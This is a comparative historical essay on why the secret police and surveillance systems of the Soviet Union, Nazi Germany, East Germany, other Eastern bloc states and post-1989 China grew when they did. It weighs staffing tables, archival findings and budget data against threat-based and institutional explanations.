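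The three historians disagree mainly about where the fear came from. Germany and Japan were a real danger to the Soviet state, but the internal conspiracy was almost entirely imaginary, and Stalin was strong enough to remove nearly every regional leader in a year without serious resistance. His regime felt threatened without being very weak, at least at home. Shearer describes a state that could not police its own villages, but that weakness explains the choice of method better than the decision to kill.

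Stalin also purged the police. Petrov finds that 241 of the 322 people who held senior NKVD posts between July 1934 and September 1938 were eventually arrested. He thinks Stalin wanted to break up their cliques. The purge was lighter in the lower ranks, with about 7.5 per cent of state security staff arrested for political crimes under Yezhov.

### The Gestapo's small staff

Göring set up the Gestapo in Prussia in April 1933, and Himmler later extended it to the whole country. It had roughly 7,000 employees in 1937, or about one for every 10,000 Germans. Robert Gellately's *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990), which changed how historians saw the organisation, showed how few staff its local offices had. The Düsseldorf office had 291 people for a district of about four million. In Würzburg, 28 officials covered all of Lower Franconia, which had some 840,000 inhabitants.

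Hitler was popular by then. Unemployment had fallen sharply, the army had marched back into the Rhineland without a fight, and the left-wing parties no longer existed as organisations. The threat explanation predicts that a regime with little to fear from its people would build a small secret police, while East Germany, which many of its citizens wanted to leave, would build an enormous one. The two cases seem to fit that prediction.

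Using Germany this way has two problems. First, Nazi leaders were uneasy about the public. They believed that a collapse of morale at home had lost the war in 1918, and the SS security service, the SD, compiled regular reports on what people were saying. Second, the Gestapo was only part of the system. Ordinary police, courts, employers and the party's block wardens, who each watched a few dozen households, all passed on information. Counting Gestapo officers therefore understates how closely Germans were monitored, much as counting secret policemen does in China.

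The Gestapo was also at its smallest when the new regime used the most open violence against its German opponents. In 1933 storm troopers and police detained well over 100,000 people, mostly communists and Social Democrats. They needed little secret intelligence because their opponents had been campaigning in public for years.

By the end of 1944 the Gestapo had about 32,000 staff, but we can't tell from that total how much of its growth was a response to threat. The regime was losing the war and its leaders dreaded another 1918, which fits the threat explanation. By then, however, the Gestapo also worked across much of occupied Europe, organised the deportation of Jews, and policed more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war inside Germany. More territory and a murderous racial programme would have required more policemen even if the leaders had been confident of victory.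 Some of the new staff were also draftees, and the Gestapo had taken over work from other agencies. A breakdown of new posts by task and year would help separate these causes, particularly for 1940 and 1941, when Germany was winning.

### Who informed the Gestapo?

Gellately explained that so few officers could enforce so many laws because they relied on reports from the public. In the Würzburg Gestapo's case files, one of the few large collections to survive, he examined 175 cases of people accused of sexual relations or friendship with Jews. In 57 per cent of them, the investigation began with a report from a member of the public. The Gestapo discovered only one case by its own observation.

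Khlevniuk, citing the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, notes that investigations usually began with a denunciation in Nazi Germany but not in Stalin's Terror. The NKVD had quotas to meet and could not wait for denunciations to arrive. In the illustrative model, unpaid informers lower the cost of surveillance, so a ruler can have a great deal of it without hiring anyone. The Gestapo's small size might therefore reflect the supply of unpaid informers as much as a leadership that felt secure.

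The share of denunciations depended heavily on the offence. Reinhard Mann's earlier study of 825 Düsseldorf cases covered a wider range of offences, and only 26 per cent of the cases began with a report from the public, while 15 per cent began with the Gestapo's own observation. Gellately's sample was bound to produce a high figure because neighbours were more likely than policemen to see private friendships. Eric Johnson, in *Nazi Terror* (1999), used files from Krefeld and Cologne to argue that the Gestapo pursued Jews, communists and troublesome clergy on its own initiative, using informers and brutal interrogation. It was often lenient with ordinary Germans who had told a joke about Hitler.

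Gellately later argued in *Backing Hitler* (2001) that the regime rested largely on consent. Richard Evans objected in a lecture, *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany*, that this leaves out most of the coercion. The Nazis had smashed the labour movement before the typical denunciation reached the Gestapo, and people who might have voted against Hitler could lose their jobs or welfare payments without the secret police being involved. Denunciations are also poor evidence of approval, since a woman could report her violent husband for listening to the BBC without having any opinion of Hitler. Mann could identify a motive in about three-fifths of the denunciations he studied, and private quarrels were more common than loyalty to the regime.

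These criticisms weaken the German evidence for the threat explanation. If much of the apparent support came from fear or habit, leaders had more reason to worry than their popularity suggests, and it is harder to explain the Gestapo's size by their confidence.

### What survives of Arendt's claim

Arendt dates the end of Soviet opposition to about 1930, which is too early because the peasant risings took place that year. Her claim that the worst terror came after the opposition had gone is otherwise fairly accurate. The Soviet leadership killed the most people in 1937 and 1938, when it faced no organised opposition and believed it had brought disorder under control. In Germany, according to Nikolaus Wachsmann's *KL* (2015), the concentration camps held fewer than 4,000 prisoners in mid-1935, about 21,000 when war broke out, and more than 700,000 in January 1945. The 1935 figure makes her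 argument look slightly stronger than it is, because ordinary prisons then held several times as many political prisoners as the camps did.

She was wrong to suggest a steady relationship between terror and opposition. Soviet terror was fierce during collectivisation, eased in 1934 and 1935, and then rose to its peak. According to the police's own statistics, death sentences then fell from more than 300,000 in 1938 to about 2,600 in 1939. They fell because Stalin had called a halt, not because opposition had revived.

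Evidence from the archives has strengthened Arendt's concept of the objective enemy. Order 00447, which nobody in the West had read when she wrote, is close to a pure example. It set the number of people the government would shoot in each province before it had investigated them. USC Shoah Foundation's *The 80th Anniversary of the NKVD Order #00447* reports that most of the victims held no important position and that witnesses often found the arrests random.

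The claim that secret police forces grew when there was nobody left to spy on holds up much less well. The Soviet political police was far smaller in 1937 than at the end of the civil war, when it had faced real enemies. It expanded again as war approached, and the Gestapo expanded during the war. Here Arendt conflated terror with surveillance. The Soviet leadership could kill hundreds of thousands of harmless people with a modest staff because it had stopped trying to find out what they had done.

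The records also do not support Arendt's view that the men at the top did not believe in the conspiracies. On a report about the Polish operation from Yezhov, his police chief, Stalin wrote, "Dig up and purge this Polish espionage mud in the future as well." He had no public to persuade there. In October 1943 Himmler told SS generals in private that if Jews had still been living in German cities as saboteurs and agitators, Germany would probably have been back in the condition of 1916 and 1917. He had described the same fear of a front inside Germany to army staff in 1937, and Arendt had taken it for a pose.

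Stalin and Yezhov could believe in the plot without caring whether each victim belonged to it. A police chief who attended Yezhov's conference in July 1937 later testified that Yezhov had called the deaths of some innocent people "inevitable". The witness was under arrest and had good reason to blame his old boss, but the remark is consistent with the quotas. Stalin and Yezhov feared particular groups because of their ideology, and once they had decided to destroy those groups, they had little use for accurate information about any one person.

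## East Germany and its neighbours: surveillance in regimes that looked stable

The Soviet and Nazi secret police both expanded around times of war, but the Stasi grew mostly in peacetime, in a country with little open unrest and, from 1973, a seat at the United Nations. The Stasi's personnel office kept careful records, so we can compare the agency's growth with events almost year by year.

### Forty years of staff figures

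The Stasi took over about 1,150 people from its predecessor agency and had about 2,700 by the end of 1950, its first year. Exact totals survive only from 1954, and Gieseke estimated the earlier ones for his Bundesarchiv handbook. The Stasi also changed whom it counted, adding foreign intelligence officers in 1958, the guard regiment in 1963 and full-time informers in 1986. The table leaves out the regiment and starts a new row when either of the other two groups is added. The growth rates are calculated from Gieseke's year-end totals, except for the last total, which is for October 1989.

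| Years | Staff at start | Staff at end | Growth per year | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–53 | 2,700 | 10,700 | 58% | "Building of socialism", then the uprising of June 1953 |
| 1953–55 | 10,700 | 14,869 | 18% | Aftermath of the uprising |
| 1955–57 | 14,869 | 14,442 | −1.4% | Unrest in Poland, revolution in Hungary |
| 1958–61 | 15,686 | 19,130 | 6.8% | Mass flight to the West, then the Berlin Wall |
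| 1961–67 | 19,130 | 27,207 | 6.0% | Closed border |
| 1967–70 | 27,207 | 35,387 | 9.2% | Prague Spring and the invasion of Czechoslovakia |
| 1970–75 | 35,387 | 50,269 | 7.3% | Treaties with the West, Helsinki accords |
| 1975–82 | 50,269 | 71,058 | 5.1% | Applications to emigrate, Solidarity in Poland |
| 1982–85 | 71,058 | 74,965 | 1.8% | Debt crisis |
| 1986–89 | 80,271 | 79,589 | −0.3% | Growing opposition groups |

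The staff grew most in absolute numbers during the long 1970s. Including the regiment, it rose by 123 per cent, from 36,555 at the end of 1968 to 81,495 at the end of 1982. But the average annual growth rate was only slightly higher than before, at 6.6 per cent from 1967 to 1982 compared with 6.3 per cent from 1958 to 1967. An agency that grows by six or seven per cent every year will add far more people in its third decade than in its first, even if nobody is more worried than before. Compound growth therefore explains part of the 1970s surge, but it doesn't explain why the growth continued for so long.

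### Uprising, Wall and Prague Spring

The Stasi roughly doubled in size in 1952, the year before the uprising. The ruling party had announced the "building of socialism", and the government had replaced the five federal states with 14 districts. The Stasi increased its local offices from 132 to 217 and had to staff them. This fits the ideological explanation fairly well. Gieseke's *The History of the Stasi* describes violence in these years as used offensively, to reshape society. But the Soviet secret police was also giving the Stasi direct instructions, so the Stasi's early size is poor evidence of what East German leaders felt.

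In June 1953 strikes over higher work quotas turned into a national revolt, which Soviet tanks put down. The Stasi had not expected it. Its minister lost his job, and for more than two years it was only a department of the interior ministry. Yet it still gained about 2,000 staff a year until 1955. According to a Bundesarchiv reader on the Stasi, the uprising haunted the leadership for good. The threat explanation predicts steady hiring after a real scare, although the Stasi had been growing faster before the uprising.

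The next crisis came in 1956, when Polish workers rioted and Hungarians briefly overthrew their communist government. East German leaders had good reason to fear the same at home, but this time the Stasi shrank slightly, in both 1956 and 1957, because its new head, Ernst Wollweber, allowed it only to replace people who had left. Gieseke could not establish why Wollweber set this limit. Growth resumed under Erich Mielke, who took over in 1957 and stayed until 1989.

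If fear was driving Stasi hiring, the Berlin Wall should have slowed it. Some 2.7 million people had left East Germany by August 1961, and closing the border made the regime much safer. The Bundesarchiv handbook finds no cutback afterwards, and staff growth slowed only from 6.8 to 6.0 per cent a year.

The Stasi's staff grew by 10 per cent in both 1968 and 1969, but the expansion began before the Prague Spring, the reform movement that Soviet-led troops crushed in August 1968. The Stasi's departments had been drawing up staffing programmes since 1965, and these brought a generous increase in posts. Personnel officers were already reviewing progress in October 1967, three months before Alexander Dubček came to power in Prague. Events there may have helped to keep the expansion going in 1969, but its earlier start favours the institutional explanation.

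### Why détente worried the Stasi

At the end of 1972 the two German states signed a treaty that opened the way to international recognition for East Germany. In 1975 its leader, Erich Honecker, signed the Helsinki accords, which confirmed Europe's borders but also committed governments to respect human rights. These were the regime's greatest diplomatic successes, but they also brought Western diplomats, accredited journalists and millions of visitors into a country that had been walled off for a decade.

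East Germany's leaders felt more exposed at home even as the country's position abroad became more secure. Mielke told his officers to watch the new embassies, the journalists, and any East Germans who tried to contact them. Gieseke quotes Walter Ulbricht, Honecker's predecessor, as calling West Germany's friendlier policy "aggression in felt slippers", though others credit his foreign minister with the phrase. The leaders had some reason for concern, since a regime that compares badly with its neighbour is safer when its citizens can't meet people from there.

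The records contain evidence of this fear, but it seems to explain only part of the growth. The counter-espionage department, which dealt with diplomats and journalists, nearly quadrupled, from 256 people in 1968 to 988 in 1982. But those 732 people were only about 3 per cent of the staff added at headquarters. Officers who checked passports and searched for wanted people made up 5.6 per cent of the ministry in the mid-1980s, or nearly 5,000 people. Even counting counter-espionage staff in the districts, most of the new employees did other work.

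Growth in some other headquarters departments is harder to connect with Western visitors:

| Headquarters department | Growth, 1968–82 |
|---|---|
| Personnel administration | 406% |
| Weapons and chemical service | 315% |
| Government communications | 308% |
| Telephone tapping | 271% |
| Bodyguards | 135% |
| Economy | 106% |
| Churches, state apparatus and opposition | 78% |

A leadership that feared its own citizens would presumably have put churches and opposition near the top of this list and the department that hired the ministry's staff near the bottom. The increase in telephone tapping could reflect either fear or better technology. Headquarters staff nearly tripled, from 12,191 to 34,481, while staff in the district administrations and their local offices, which were closest to the population, only doubled. The comparison is slightly unfair because the districts did much of the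 domestic monitoring and may have assigned more of their new staff to it. Still, this pattern looks more like a ministry enlarging itself than a response to one particular danger.

The dates also count against détente as the main cause. Growth had accelerated by 1968, well before the treaties, and it slowed after Helsinki, just when tens of thousands of East Germans were applying to leave and some were citing the accords in support. (Gieseke's text puts the largest yearly increase, 4,608 people, in the treaty year of 1972. His own table gives 3,206 for that year and has larger increases in 1968, 1969 and 1973.)

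### From arrests to Zersetzung

In the 1950s the Stasi beat prisoners, kidnapped opponents from West Berlin and staged show trials. The East German government could not easily continue this while seeking recognition abroad. According to the Bundesarchiv, the leadership wanted to conceal persecution, and in the 1970s the Stasi turned increasingly to preventive surveillance and to what it called *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"). *Zersetzung* meant covertly disrupting people's lives so that they lacked the standing, friends or confidence to organise anything.

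Under a directive of January 1976, officers were to ruin a person's reputation by mixing true and false claims, arrange for them to fail at work, and spread suspicion inside groups. This required knowing far more about the target than an arrest did. To convince a pastor's friends that he was an informer, an officer had to find out who they were, what they already suspected and whom they believed. Victims often never learned why their careers or friendships had collapsed.

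Too few people appear to have done this labour-intensive work for it to explain the surge in staff, as several historians have suggested it does. If they were right, surveillance grew because violence had become diplomatically damaging, and the leaders need not have been more afraid than before. Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, reports that the department responsible for churches, culture and opposition had 461 people in autumn 1989, and almost 1,500 with its district branches. That is about 1.6 per cent of the Stasi's staff. Other units also took part in Zersetzung, but they would have to account for a very large share of the new posts for the explanation to hold. The directive also came eight years after growth accelerated.

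### Mielke's empire

Gieseke (1999), in *„Genossen erster Kategorie“*, emphasises the Stasi's "voracity". It took tasks away from the police and army or set up its own units to check their work, and it ran passport control, bodyguards and a regiment of soldiers. The police stayed at about 100,000 people and the army at about 150,000, while the Stasi grew from about 22,000 in 1960 (including the regiment) to 91,000 in 1989. If general alarm had caused this growth, we might expect the police and army to have grown too. The contrast is not conclusive, because a government could also prefer secret policemen for attracting less attention abroad, but an ambitious minister is a simpler explanation.

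Few people could stop Mielke from expanding the Stasi. The Bundesarchiv handbook describes how the Stasi drew up its own plans within broad growth targets, and the state planners had to give its requests priority. In 1989 the planners' chairman asked for basic figures on the Stasi's workforce and wage bill. Mielke objected, and the party secretaries responsible dropped the request.

Honecker claimed after his fall that Mielke had repeatedly told him the Stasi had 35,000 people. If Mielke did, the staff figures reflect what he feared or wanted and are little evidence of what the rest of the leadership thought. Gieseke finds the claim implausible because a ministry deciding its own size would have been very unusual, and he presumes that Honecker and Mielke discussed the basic figures for its money and equipment. A former Stasi district chief recalled instead that Mielke informed Honecker of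 the numbers but made the decisions himself. The Politburo's minutes contain no discussion of the matter.

Gieseke is probably right that the leaders never trusted their own people. He also thinks that their need for security kept growing, but the internal papers he found mostly refer to a "high need for cadres" as if it were self-evident, without explaining it. Without better evidence of growing fear, we risk inferring the fear from the hiring and then using it to explain the hiring. A steady level of distrust would be enough to explain why the party never refused Mielke's requests for staff, and his ministry's habits would explain why he kept making them.

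The ideological explanation works less well for these years. *The History of the Stasi* argues that once the system was established, repression served mainly to keep the party in power, so the ministry added most of its staff after the great effort to remake society was over. Ideology still helped determine what its officers regarded as dangerous. Gieseke's essay describes how they judged clothes, haircuts and sexual behaviour as signs of a friend or an enemy, so a teenager with long hair could become a matter of state security.

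### Less money, more opposition

The threat explanation and the opportunity explanation make opposite predictions for East Germany in the early 1980s. Solidarity, the independent trade union in neighbouring Poland, had won millions of members, and peace and environmental groups were meeting in East German churches. At the same time, East Germany was close to defaulting on its foreign debts, and in 1983 it needed a West German bank loan of a billion marks.

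The shortage of money finally led Mielke to order in January 1983 that staff numbers should in principle not rise. He cited the state of the economy, cuts in his ministry's resources and the small number of young people about to reach working age, and added that such a large staff increased the security risks. Departments found ways round the order, so growth slowed to below 2 per cent a year but did not stop. A second attempt in 1986 was more successful, and the total hardly changed from 1987.

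The Stasi expanded quickly while the regime looked stable and stopped growing as the regime's difficulties accumulated. Anyone who took its growth as a sign of weakness would have thought the regime weaker in 1973 than in 1987, two years before it collapsed.

### Informers are harder to count

The size of the informer network may have followed threats to the regime more closely than the size of the Stasi's staff did. Stasi-Mediathek describes growth spurts around the 1953 uprising, just before the Wall was built and during détente, and high numbers in the 1980s as opposition spread. It puts the total at over 200,000 in the mid-1970s and about 189,000 in 1989, or one informer for every 89 East Germans. This pattern would make sense because officers could recruit informers faster than the ministry could vet and train new officers.

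The evidence for this timing is thin. Vollnhals (2009), a review of the standard statistical study, reports that reliable national totals exist only for 1983 to 1985 and for 1988. The estimated peak of 203,000 in 1977, which excludes informers for foreign intelligence, is an extrapolation from very few sources. In the district of Frankfurt an der Oder, where better figures survive, the number of informers rose from 533 in 1952 to 2,986 in 1965 and did not peak until 1985, at 4,977.

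Between 1965 and 1985 the Stasi's workforce in the district tripled, from 704 to 2,193, but its informers increased by only two-thirds. The number of informers per employee fell from more than four to just over two. If the extra staff were meant to hear more from the population, they were not very productive, though they may have given each informer more attention.

Historians also disagree about who counts as an informer. Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued in 2013 that the total of 189,000 includes two doubtful groups: people who lent the Stasi a flat for secret meetings, and officials who would have spoken to it anyway as part of their jobs. The BStU, the agency that then held the files, tested his objection in its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014). Of 502 usable files on secret meeting places, 49 per cent involved no informer, because the Stasi had rented or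 borrowed the rooms itself. The Stasi's own statistics imply a share of about 20 per cent. The BStU suspected that officers destroyed a larger share of the files on real people in 1989, which would have distorted the sample.

In the town of Nordhausen, the agency examined all 144 surviving files on active informers of the second kind. Thirteen contained no reports and 51 contained only reports about work, but 43 of the informers had passed on information from their private lives. The agency kept both groups in the national total but warned that the Stasi was counting files. Many registered informers had supplied nothing for years.

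### Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania

Estimates of the ratio of secret police staff to population in the late 1980s depend on which services they include, but the usual figures differ widely between countries.

| Country | People per member of staff |
|---|---|
| East Germany | 180 |
| Soviet Union (with border troops) | 595 |
| Czechoslovakia | 867 |
| Romania | about 1,550 |
| Poland | about 1,575 |

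Poland had by far the most rebellious population in the bloc, with major revolts in 1956, 1970, 1976 and 1980, but its secret police was among the smallest for its population. If fear determined the size of these forces, Poland's would have been larger relative to its population than East Germany's. Polish leaders may have judged that closer surveillance could not control a country with a powerful Catholic Church and millions of private farmers. They made concessions, borrowed abroad to raise living standards and, when those failed, sent in the army.

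Changes over time in Poland fit the threat explanation much better. The Stalinist security ministry had about 33,000 staff in 1953. The upheaval of 1956 led to less surveillance, as a new leadership that wanted to win the public over cut the service to roughly 10,000. But surveillance expanded after the crisis of 1980–81, which nearly brought down the regime. The government imposed martial law in December 1981, and over the following years the number of secret informers roughly tripled, from about 30,000 to about 90,000. The staff reached some 24,000 by 1989.

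In Czechoslovakia, the secret police was divided and partly paralysed during the reforms of 1968, when some of its officers sided with Dubček. The leaders Moscow installed afterwards had to purge it before they could rely on it, and they rebuilt it in the 1970s. They also relied heavily on expulsions and dismissals, which were cheaper than surveillance. Nearly half a million people left the Communist Party or lost their membership, and many also lost their professions. Having to stoke boilers for a living could deter a historian from dissent without the secret police watching him, so the size of its staff does not reflect this form of control.

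Romania's Securitate had a terrifying reputation but only about 15,000 staff in 1989. Many Romanians believed its informers were everywhere, which helped deter dissent at no extra cost to the state. The state also made citizens assist in their own surveillance. From 1983, typewriter owners had to register their machines with the police and supply a sample of the type, so that officers could trace anonymous leaflets. The decree came during severe austerity, which is consistent with a frightened government that had little money. Romania's staff figures are too incomplete to show whether hiring rose before or after particular crises.

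All these police forces first expanded greatly between about 1948 and 1953, under Soviet direction, in countries with very different levels of resistance. After that they diverged. The Polish and Czechoslovak police rebuilt after open challenges, while the Stasi kept growing between such challenges. Fear therefore helps explain when some of these regimes expanded surveillance, but it poorly predicts how much they had. East Germany was the richest country in the bloc and could afford more policemen than Romania. Its people also had a wealthier German state next door, which offered them citizenship and which they saw on television every evening.

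### The danger of choosing a famous failure

The Stasi dominates this subject partly because outsiders can read its files. *The History of the Stasi* describes the decision to open them as unequalled anywhere in the world. Officers destroyed or removed about a quarter of the material in 1989–90, but 111 miles of files remain. The Stasi has since become the standard comparison for all kinds of surveillance. Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, recalls that after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic spying in 2013, an artist projected the words "United Stasi of America" onto the US embassy in Berlin.

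Secret police files usually become available after a regime has fallen. Suppose ten dictatorships build enormous surveillance systems and three of them collapse. Historians will then have three archives to work in, all from regimes that built a huge secret police and later collapsed. The other seven regimes keep their records closed and attract much less research. Anyone who generalised from the open archives would conclude that mass surveillance is always followed by collapse.

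Several of the missing cases are well known. Cuba set up neighbourhood committees in 1960 to watch for enemies of the revolution, and its government outlasted the Soviet Union by decades. North Korea assigns every household to a neighbourhood unit that monitors it, and the Kim family's rule survived a 1990s famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. In Syria, the Assad family relied on many rival intelligence agencies and held power for 54 years before it fell in 2024. Taiwan, by Greitens's count, had more internal security staff per person than East Germany, and its ruling party was never overthrown. The party ended martial law in 1987, won the first direct presidential election in 1996, and held the presidency until it lost the next election.

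## China since 1989: what the timing of the build-up shows

China's security agencies have not opened their files, so historians cannot compare hiring with events year by year as they can for the Stasi. They work instead from budgets, purchasing notices, local yearbooks and a few leaked speeches. These sources are enough to show the order of the main steps in the build-up and what happened before each one.

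### Fear without money

In spring 1989 students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and at the height of the protests about a million people were demonstrating in the city. On the night of 3 June the army shot its way towards the square and killed at least several hundred people. Minxin Pei said in the interview *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024) that the Communist Party learned from this to use preventive repression, because the crackdown had damaged its credibility and exposed its weakness, and its leaders never wanted to repeat it. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe later in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

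The party responded in 1990 by restoring its central political-legal committee, which oversees the police, prosecutors and courts. Reformers had reduced it to a small advisory group two years before. The social-order targets for local officials followed in 1991. These measures reversed a reform already under way, so it is hard to believe that a calm leadership would have taken them.

China's badly frightened leadership set up committees and targets because it could afford them. By the mid-1990s government revenue had fallen to little more than a tenth of national income, and the state could not have paid for a national camera network.

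### The Golden Shield

In September 1998 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, decided to build the Golden Shield, a national computer network for police records. Local forces had kept household registrations, criminal records and lists of fugitives on paper or on separate computers, so an officer in Guangzhou had no quick way to check on a man from Sichuan. The network connected these databases and let officers search them by identity number. The ministry built the first phase between 2003 and 2006. (Foreign writers often confuse the Golden Shield with the Great Firewall, the separate system that blocks foreign websites.)

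The ministry decided to build the network seven months before the Falun Gong demonstration of April 1999, so the demonstration cannot have prompted the decision. About 10,000 followers of the spiritual movement, which the party later banned, gathered without warning outside the leadership's compound in Beijing. The demonstration may have helped the ministry to get money, and police certainly used the network against Falun Gong afterwards.

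Other pressures coincided with the start of the Golden Shield. State firms were dismissing workers by the million, and activists tried to register an opposition party in the summer of 1998. More than 100 million migrants were living away from the places where the police held their papers, which would have troubled any police force. The government had also been computerising customs, taxation and banking since 1993 through other "Golden" projects, and the Golden Shield looks mostly like the police's share of this programme. Worried leaders had an extra reason to approve it, but the timing can be explained without that reason.

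### Grids and cameras

Grid management divides a city or county into small areas, called grids, and assigns an attendant to each. Pei puts a typical grid at about 300 households, or 1,000 people. The attendant patrols with a smartphone and reports problems with safety, traffic, rubbish or "social stability" to the next level up, which either deals with them or passes them on. The system is meant to show higher officials what is happening on every street in real time. Pei thinks it still doesn't work as well as designed, because attendants need wages and somebody has to combine millions of small reports.

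Dongcheng, a district in central Beijing, introduced the grids in 2004. Its early patrols spent much of their time on missing manhole covers and illegal rubbish tips. By the time the party leadership endorsed the model for the whole country in 2013, it had also become a tool of stability maintenance. So the public-order explanation accounts fairly well for the origin of the grids, and worries about unrest help to explain why the party spread them.

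Skynet and Sharp Eyes are China's two large camera programmes. Pei told Kuo that the police ministry developed Skynet in the mid-2000s, that it covers only cities, and that only the police have access to it. Facial recognition was not good enough to use then, but it was by the time Sharp Eyes began in 2016. Local political-legal committees run Sharp Eyes, and much of it covers rural areas. Local governments, businesses and housing estates pay for many of the cameras. Some of the Sharp Eyes equipment only replaces old Skynet equipment.

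Leaders had reasons for concern before both programmes. The police counted about 10,000 "mass incidents", meaning protests, riots and group petitions, in 1994 and 74,000 in 2004. Popular movements had also just overthrown governments in Georgia and Ukraine. Before Sharp Eyes, Uyghur militants carried out deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014. However, neither programme targeted only these dangers. In 2015 nine government bodies called for cameras to cover all key public areas nationwide by 2020, in quiet places as well as troubled ones.

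The opportunity explanation fits the cameras better. Cities had become much richer by the mid-2000s, and the second programme started when the software matured. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), a study of some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020, describes an "unprecedented surveillance shopping spree" that reached tiny hamlets. It found that the resulting systems were at best partly coordinated. Leaders buying equipment against a definite enemy would presumably have insisted that the systems work together, but local officials with money and a coverage target had less reason to.

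### Informers behind the cameras

Pei told China Leadership Monitor that the backbone of the system is "labor and organization", and his book *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that cameras are not its core. The party can ask members of its cells in villages, factories and universities to keep watch, usually without pay. Political-legal committees coordinate the work. Every year the central one sets an agenda for domestic security and passes it down through a series of meetings. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target.

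Pei estimates from disclosures in county yearbooks that 9.8 to 15.4 million people, or 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, serve as ordinary informants (*xinxiyuan*). The higher percentage is close to the share of East Germans who informed for the Stasi. He also estimates that two blacklists cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, including repeat petitioners, religious believers, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities.

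Pei told Cheung that only about 3 per cent of what the ordinary informants report concerns people such as dissidents or Falun Gong followers, and the rest describes what is going on in society. The police also recruit their own informers. A police gazetteer from Shaanxi province indicates that about 10 per cent of these infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, another 40 per cent watch places such as stations and libraries, and the remainder pass on whatever they hear.

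These numbers are probably imprecise, because Pei has to extrapolate from the counties whose yearbooks happened to mention informants. An informant may be someone who writes every week or someone who agreed to help once and forgot about it. Like the Stasi's registers, the Chinese lists probably include many inactive people, because officials with recruitment targets have an incentive to pad them.

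Pei's sources may also exaggerate the role of labour. Yearbooks highlight local recruitment, but the technical details of the camera and phone systems are secret, and Pei admits that outsiders know little about how they work. He also says that the police in Shanghai know a traveller from Beijing has arrived the moment he turns on his phone, which no number of Stasi informers could have achieved. It would be safer to say that the system needs both labour and technology.

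Pei's estimates are of little use for timing, because they are snapshots and not an annual series. The police began keeping lists of suspect residents in the 1950s, so Tiananmen may have enlarged and reorganised the human part of the system but didn't create it.

### Does China spend more on domestic security than on defence?

Adrian Zenz, who studies China's policy towards minorities, assembled the national totals for 2007 to 2017 in the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Domestic Security Spending*. The table adds growth rates and shares of GDP, calculated from official national accounts.

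| Year | Domestic security (billion yuan) | Growth | Share of GDP | Compared with official defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 349 | | 1.29% | 98% |
| 2008 | 406 | 16.5% | 1.27% | 97% |
| 2009 | 474 | 16.9% | 1.36% | 96% |
| 2010 | 552 | 16.3% | 1.34% | 103% |
| 2011 | 630 | 14.3% | 1.29% | 105% |
| 2012 | 711 | 12.8% | 1.32% | 106% |
| 2013 | 779 | 9.5% | 1.31% | 105% |
| 2014 | 836 | 7.3% | 1.30% | 101% |
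| 2015 | 938 | 12.2% | 1.36% | 103% |
| 2016 | 1,103 | 17.6% | 1.48% | 113% |
| 2017 | 1,240 | 12.4% | 1.49% | 119% |

The comparison in the last column is a poor guide to what the leadership fears, for several reasons. Commentators often conclude from it that the party fears its own people more than any foreign army, and the Heritage Foundation's *China Copes With Insecurity by Boosting National Security Spending* interprets the increases of 2016 and 2017 this way.

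The domestic line is a poor measure of surveillance spending. It covers the secret services, but also courts (including those that hear divorces), prosecutors, the justice system, ordinary police and the paramilitary People's Armed Police. Zenz says it also omits billions of dollars spent on surveillance technology and urban security projects, which appear under other headings.

The official defence figure is too low. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* reports that leading unofficial estimates are 30 to 40 per cent higher. Adding 30 per cent to the 2017 figure gives about 1.36 trillion yuan, more than the 1.24 trillion for domestic security. On that estimate, the claim that China spends more on domestic security than on defence was false even in 2017, when it looked strongest.

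Even if the claim were true, it would not mean much, because governments can spend more on public order and safety than on defence without expecting a revolution. In 2019 the governments of the European Union together spent about 1.7 per cent of GDP on police, courts, prisons and fire services and 1.2 per cent on defence.

Greitens's *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity* (2017) finds that domestic security spending did not grow as a share of all government expenditure from 1992 to 2012. It was also modest by foreign standards. Greitens put spending in 2013 at $489 per person in the United States and $393 in Russia, while the Chinese total for that year works out to about $92 per person. Chinese wages are lower, so a dollar buys more policing there. Zenz's adjustment for prices raises the Chinese total for 2017 to $349 billion, more than double the American total but still about half the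 American figure per person. Greitens argued mainly against treating the budget as proof of a powerful state, but her argument applies equally to treating it as proof of a fragile one.

Changes in domestic security spending over time are more informative. Between 2007 and 2017 it rose to about 3.6 times its starting level, or 2.75 times after consumer price inflation, while GDP in current prices roughly tripled. The years from 2008 to 2011 brought riots in Tibet and Xinjiang, the Beijing Olympics, a manifesto for constitutional government signed by thousands of people, and online calls for a Chinese version of the Arab uprisings, and leaders spoke a great deal about stability. Spending grew very fast in those years, but the economy grew nearly as fast, and domestic security took the same share of GDP in 2011 as in 2007. These figures show no clear national surge in spending driven by alarm.

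The share did rise after 2014, under Xi Jinping, and there is some evidence that he was alarmed before then. In December 2012, weeks after he became party leader, he warned officials that the Soviet party had collapsed because nobody was man enough to resist, according to leaked notes of the speech. An internal party document of April 2013 listed constitutional democracy, independent journalism and civil society among the dangers. Both records predate the increase, so they can be used to test whether a sense of threat led to it. But the government also raised civil servants' pay in 2015 and 2016, which would have increased the cost of police and judges even if their work stayed the same.

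National public security spending was about 1.39 trillion yuan in both 2019 and 2020, or roughly 1.4 per cent of GDP, according to the statistics bureau. The annual budget report now gives this spending only at the central level, although local governments do most of it. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) puts central spending at 243.8 billion yuan in 2025. Report.az's *China sharply increases military spending* gives the central budget for 2026 as 258.27 billion, an increase of 5.9 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for defence. Consumer prices barely rose in 2025, so the planners probably intended a real increase. The 5.9 per cent increase is somewhat larger than the 4.4 per cent planned for all government spending, according to BOFIT's *China's budget promises no major changes from last year* (2026).

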